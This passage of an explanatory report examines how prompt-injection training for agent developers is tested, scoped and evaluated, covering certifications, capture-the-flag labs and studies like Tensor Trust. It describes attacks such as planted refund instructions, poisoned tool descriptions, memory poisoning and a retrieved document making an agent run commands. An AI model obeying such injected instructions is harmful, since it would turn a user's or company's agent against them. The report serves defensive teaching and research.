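The comparison helps show that the instruction caused the refunds, since an agent might refund a late parcel by mistake. The learner should also clear the agent's memory between runs, because one success could influence the next run.

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. Three successes is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. A retest after a repair can mislead for the same reason. If an attack still works 10% of the time, all 20 attempts will fail about one time in eight. A repair in code is easier to check, because a tester can send a £900 request straight to the refund tool and confirm that the tool rejects it.

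An attack with a low success rate may still matter. OpenAI (2026) pays outside researchers for reports of attacks that hijack its agents, but only if they work at least 50% of the time. In tianpan.co's example, a researcher reports 12 successes in 50 attempts, or 24%, which wouldn't qualify. Yet if attempts are independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's threshold is a reasonable way to limit how many reports it has to check, but a learner shouldn't use it to decide whether a flaw is dangerous.

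Reporting an attack can spread it. Players in Tensor Trust often reused attacks that had beaten them, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest testing whether security tools should describe the technique without showing the full text. People repairing an agent usually need the text to reproduce the problem and check the fix. A description is often enough for a wider audience, such as readers of a public incident database.

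### Permission to test

All these exercises take place on systems whose owners have agreed to the attacks. OWASP's *Meet FinBot* allows only ethical use of the FinBot demo and warns that all activity is monitored and logged. Sending the same attacks to a real company's agent without permission could be a crime, even if the tester means to help.

Learn Prompting advises the tester and the owner to agree before testing on which applications, model versions and actions are in scope. Agents make this harder because they connect to other companies' services. A shop can authorise a test of its own support agent, but not an attack on its payment provider. OpenAI's rules require anyone testing MCP connections to comply with the third parties' terms. The rules also exclude jailbreaks, so researchers have to be able to tell a jailbreak from a prompt injection before they submit a report.

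For the refund scenario, the owner could supply a copy of the agent with invented customers and a payment service in test mode. The agreement should also set a maximum number of attempts and name who can stop the test and who will remove planted text afterwards. If a test has to use the shop's real systems, a ticket left in the agent's memory or document store could keep affecting real customers.

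## Whether the training matches the threat and improves practice

A course can cover every form of prompt injection without making its students better at protecting an agent, and one that leaves out half of the attacks might still improve their habits a great deal. Syllabuses and exam objectives are evidence of what a course covers, but finding out whether the training works requires testing what people do after it.

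### Which attacks the courses cover

SecAI+ is the easiest programme to check because CompTIA publishes detailed objectives. CompTIA's *SecAI+ Certification Exam Objectives* (2025) lists prompt injection as a single item. It mentions MCP servers only as tools for a security team's own work, alongside chatbots and browser plug-ins. It doesn't mention agents' memory, tool descriptions or attacks that spread between agents. Its closest reference to images and audio is "modality limits", a control that restricts which kinds of input a system accepts.

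Candidates might still get questions on these attacks, because the lists aren't exhaustive and CompTIA keeps updating the questions. Two items on the list of attacks, "manipulating application integrations" and "AI supply chain attacks", are also broad enough to include a poisoned tool description. But a trainer who builds a course from the list would have no particular reason to teach that example.

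The practical courses come closer to the attacks that researchers have demonstrated against agents.

| Form of attack | SecAI+ objectives | Practical training that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Not separated from direct injection | SEC536, AIRTP+, AI Red Teamer, AI1 |
| Tool descriptions | MCP only as an aid to security work | FinBot; SEC411, SEC536, SEC545 and AI-300 have material on MCP |
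| Memory | Not named | SEC411, SEC536, AI-300 |
| Spread between agents | Not named | SEC536, SEC545, AI-300 |
| Images and audio | "Modality limits", as a control | PentesterLab (audio) |

Training that covers MCP may not cover poisoned tool descriptions. For instance, SEC545 teaches how a server checks its callers, but those checks wouldn't protect an agent from a malicious tool description on a server its user chose to install. The thin coverage of images and audio matters less for now, since few documented attacks have used them.

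Tool descriptions deserve more attention than they get. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 22.8% had at least one skill. Snyk, which sells security tools for developers, also reports 392 confirmed findings of prompt injection in tool descriptions. That count doesn't show whether any agent followed the injected instructions, but about half of these developers had connected an agent to tool descriptions that someone else may have written.

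### An exam built on an older list

CompTIA expects candidates to use OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications but doesn't name an edition. Its own list of attacks closely follows the 2023 edition and includes all ten categories, some slightly reworded.

OWASP had already revised its list of risks in the 2025 edition, published in November 2024. It dropped insecure plug-in design and model theft as separate entries, replaced overreliance with misinformation, and widened model denial of service into "unbounded consumption". It also added system prompt leakage and vector and embedding weaknesses. CompTIA's list of attacks includes neither addition, although CompTIA lists embeddings and vector storage elsewhere as data security topics.

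The old names do little harm by themselves. "Insecure plug-in design" fairly describes a flaw that is still serious, such as the online shop's refund tool accepting any amount. A bigger problem is that the 2023 categories don't fit agents very well. A candidate who knows them all may not think to ask whether an agent can save a stranger's text to its memory, or whether it will treat another agent's message as true. OWASP's separate list for agents covers these questions better, but it came out about two months before the exam's launch, so its absence is understandable.

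Any fixed exam on this subject will become outdated quickly. Questions that require candidates to trace untrusted text through an unfamiliar agent would probably stay useful longer than questions that depend on knowing category names.

### Attack, defence and what to teach about each

Six of the specialist programmes mainly teach attack, and only SEC545 mainly teaches design. University programming courses have the opposite emphasis. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Teaching of Security Concepts in Programming Courses* (Torbunova, Ashraf and Porres, 2024) reviewed 24 studies published between 2010 and 2023. All 24 covered countermeasures, but only four had students experience the harm in practice, for example by gaining unauthorised access to a system.

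The best reason to teach developers to attack agents is that they seldom test their own this way. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub. In 152 of them, the agent could do similar things by several routes. Of these, 93% had some form of approval or authorisation and 70% had sandboxing or another form of isolation. But the projects didn't always apply their controls to every route. An agent might, for instance, need approval to delete a file with its file tool but not to delete it by running a command. The projects also rarely had tests for adversarial attacks or for failures that take several steps.

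These developers evidently know that agents need controls, but fewer are in the habit of checking whether someone can get around them. Practice at attacking agents could teach that habit. Dai and colleagues could examine only what was in the repositories, so some projects may have had private tests, and some of the controls may not have worked.

However, most people who need this training will design or approve agents, not attack them. Someone can be very good at deceiving a model and know little about limiting its permissions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also describes a criticism that many red teams focus too narrowly on the model and neglect the production system around it. Attack training can have the same problem, for example when a learner spends a day persuading a chatbot to reveal a password.

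*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a university course in which students attack an agent and then study a repaired version. Students start with an agent that answers questions about a database through a ready-made set of tools, and find that a user can make it delete data. They then work with an agent whose single tool runs one fixed query and accepts only letters and digits as a username. In a later exercise, they plant an instruction in a document that an agent will retrieve, and the agent runs a command on the machine.

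The repaired database agent is a good example of containment because even a completely deceived model can't delete anything. But its one tool looks up the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for any user it is given, without checking who is asking. A teacher could also use the example to show that a narrow tool can still be a confused deputy.

What students learn about defence matters as much as how long they spend on it. SecAI+ covers a reasonable mixture of defences. CompTIA lists prompt firewalls, guardrails and templates, which are all meant to control the model's behaviour, but it also lists least privilege and has a separate objective on access controls, including those for agents. It mentions sandboxes only in a list of suggested equipment. The objectives include testing guardrails but don't mention attackers who adapt to them. A candidate could therefore test a filter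 against a fixed list of attacks, see it block them all, and not realise that an adaptive attacker might still get past it.

AIRTP+ is better placed to teach adaptive testing because its main instructor co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*. For someone who will build agents, practice in adaptive testing and SEC536's attention to design choices matter more than the number of attacks in the syllabus.

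### Whether training changes what people do

No published study appears to have measured whether people who take a course on prompt injection go on to build, test or approve safer agents. Comparing people with and without a certificate wouldn't be enough to show that a course helped. CompTIA recommends several years of experience before taking SecAI+, so those who pass would probably build safer agents than most people even if they had never taken it.

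The closest evidence comes from Tensor Trust, the game in which players could read the attacks that beat them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that similar attacks became less successful after players changed their defences, though the size of the improvement depended heavily on how similarity was defined.

| Later attacks included in the comparison | Fall in success rate, relative to attacks on other players |
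|---|---|
| The same text only | 47.4 percentage points |
| Texts with very similar wording | 37.8 points |
| Texts with similar wording (the main analysis) | 24.5 points |
| Texts with more loosely similar wording | 16.5 points |

The uncertainty ranges of neighbouring rows overlap, though those of the first and last do not, and each row uses a somewhat different set of breaches. Still, we would expect this pattern if players mainly repaired their defences against the attack they had just seen. A course that drills students on a fixed set of attacks could easily have the same result. The comparison with real training is loose, though, because nobody taught these players, and they could defend themselves only by changing their instructions, access code or model, with no permissions to narrow.

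Players also copied what the game rewarded. Within a week, they reused 10% of the attacks that had beaten them, but only 1% of near misses. In a near miss, the model began by granting access but then added more words, so the game scored the attack as a failure. Yet after 58% of near misses, the same attacker broke in within an hour. Defenders should therefore treat a near miss as a warning, and exercises that give points only for a captured flag may not teach people to notice near misses.

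Capture-the-flag games were part of security teaching long before prompt injection was. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) describes two games set as homework in a course with 120 students, 37 of whom joined the study. Students' total game scores, including bonus challenges, correlated at 0.50 with their marks on the rest of the course. The games therefore seem to measure some of the same ability as exams, but the correlation can't show that playing them improved anyone's skills, because able students would tend to do well at both.

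The scores had other weaknesses. Hints were free and students had more than three weeks for each game, so at least half of them got full marks before bonuses. Vykopal and colleagues also found signs of copying, including two cases in which a student submitted the flag for a challenge that was still locked. Prompt injection labs would have the same problems, and a single flag there is even weaker evidence of skill because the attack may have worked by chance.

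Other studies of security games mostly report what players thought of the games. *Cracking Aegis* (2025) had 22 people play an attacker trying to obtain private information, and they reported being more careful with their own data afterwards. That is encouraging, but people often report good intentions just after a lesson.

Research on secure programming courses has the same problem. Of the 24 studies that Torbunova and colleagues reviewed, 17 gave students a survey afterwards that didn't test their knowledge. Four of those also set a knowledge test, and only seven of the 24 analysed code. Even a randomised study can be inconclusive if it relies on self-ratings. In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, Frazier and Damevski (2026) randomly assigned 71 students to see a security flaw either in their own project or in a textbook example. Students'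 comments favoured the flaws in their own code, but the two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly on any of six questions about learning.

Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Aware but Unprepared*, studied behaviour, and their results are much less encouraging for teachers. They gave 61 students two ordinary programming tasks that didn't mention security, and a coding assistant secretly altered to suggest insecure code. Fifty-one of the students had completed a security course and nine were taking one.

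On the first task, 58 students submitted the insecure code, and 60 did on the second. Before the tasks, 31 students had said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code, but 28 of them still submitted the insecure version of the first task. Two of the other three avoided the flaw by asking the assistant for a secure method at the start.

This shows that people can take a security course and then fail to use it when nothing reminds them to. It doesn't prove that such courses are useless, because Park and colleagues had almost nobody without security teaching to compare the students with. Among the 21 students who could be matched across both surveys, the share expressing distrust rose from 48% to 71% after the students received a report on their mistakes. Nobody tested whether those 21 then wrote safer code.

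The result probably carries over to prompt injection fairly well in one respect, because a developer who has to build an email assistant by Friday also has a task that doesn't mention security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports a similar habit among working engineers. Engineers who could name common types of vulnerability still left security out of their first requests to coding assistants and expected to catch problems in review. But a flaw in a few lines of code is easier to point out than an agent with too much access, so training that fixes one might not fix the other.

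Phishing training teaches people to recognise deceptive messages that they read themselves. In an indirect injection, the model reads the message and the user may never see it, so even perfect phishing training wouldn't have helped the office worker whose assistant forwarded the bank's email. Phishing training is more relevant to approval requests, where a person has to pick out one bad request from many harmless ones.

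Some of the effort put into training might be better put into tools. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) argues that researchers should supply ready-made protections, such as hardened sandboxes that can be added with a simple call, so that developers don't need to be experts in prompt injection. *From Preventive to Reactive* cites an experiment in which security prompts and warning messages reduced the use of insecure code. Relying on tools seems right for protections that nearly every agent needs. But even with a sandbox, someone has to decide whether a support agent should be able to issue refunds, and that person needs to understand what an attacker could do with that ability.

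### What practitioners know about the attack

Security leaders have heard of prompt injection. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) surveyed 160 security and data leaders in August and September 2025, and 58% named it as a risk. NeuralTrust sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in finding concern. The survey also measured worry rather than knowledge, and someone who names prompt injection as a risk can still believe that a filter or a firmer system prompt solves it.

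There seems to be no independent survey that tests what developers or security staff know about prompt injection. The closest research covers attacks on machine learning in general, such as poisoned training data. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a security education were more likely to be concerned about such attacks. They found no clear link between concern and an education in machine learning. With only 12 respondents, one or two different answers could have changed these findings.

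Kakkad and colleagues also summarise larger interview studies. In one, covering 28 organisations, most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. In another, with 72 participants, awareness of security and privacy threats was low because practitioners put functionality first. Both studies cover older attacks, and awareness of prompt injection may be much higher now.

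A useful survey would have people solve a problem instead of rating their concern. For example, respondents could read a description of an email assistant and choose which of five changes would prevent a stranger from stealing mail through it. Those who chose a firmer system prompt would show a specific gap in their knowledge that a course could address.

### A study that could answer the question

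A company or university could randomly divide developers into two groups, teach one about prompt injection, and have everyone build the same agent. The other group should take an equally long course on something else, such as general software testing, because any extra training might make people more careful. The instructions for building the agent shouldn't mention security, since developers often have to remember it for themselves.

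Attackers who don't know which group built which agent would then have the same time and money to attack each one, and could adapt to its defences. For each agent, the researchers would record what the attackers stole or damaged, the most harm its permissions would allow, and how many legitimate requests it completed.

The study would have to be much larger than most classroom experiments. Suppose attackers can steal data from 40% of the agents built by untrained developers and 20% of those built by trained ones. The researchers would need about 80 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With 20 in each, they would miss it about 70% of the time.

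A third group could receive hardened tools but no course, to test whether better tools can replace training. The researchers could also bring everyone back six months later to build a different agent, then attack that agent in ways the course hadn't covered. If the trained group did better only against familiar attacks, the course, like losing a round of Tensor Trust, would have done little to prepare them for new ones.

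Researchers could test people who approve agents by giving them a set of suppliers' proposals, some with an unnecessary permission or a missing check. They would count how many of these flaws the participants found and how many sound proposals the participants rejected.

A large employer that already plans to train all its developers could run such a study without much extra teaching. It could choose at random who takes the course first, then compare the agents that both groups build before the second group takes it.
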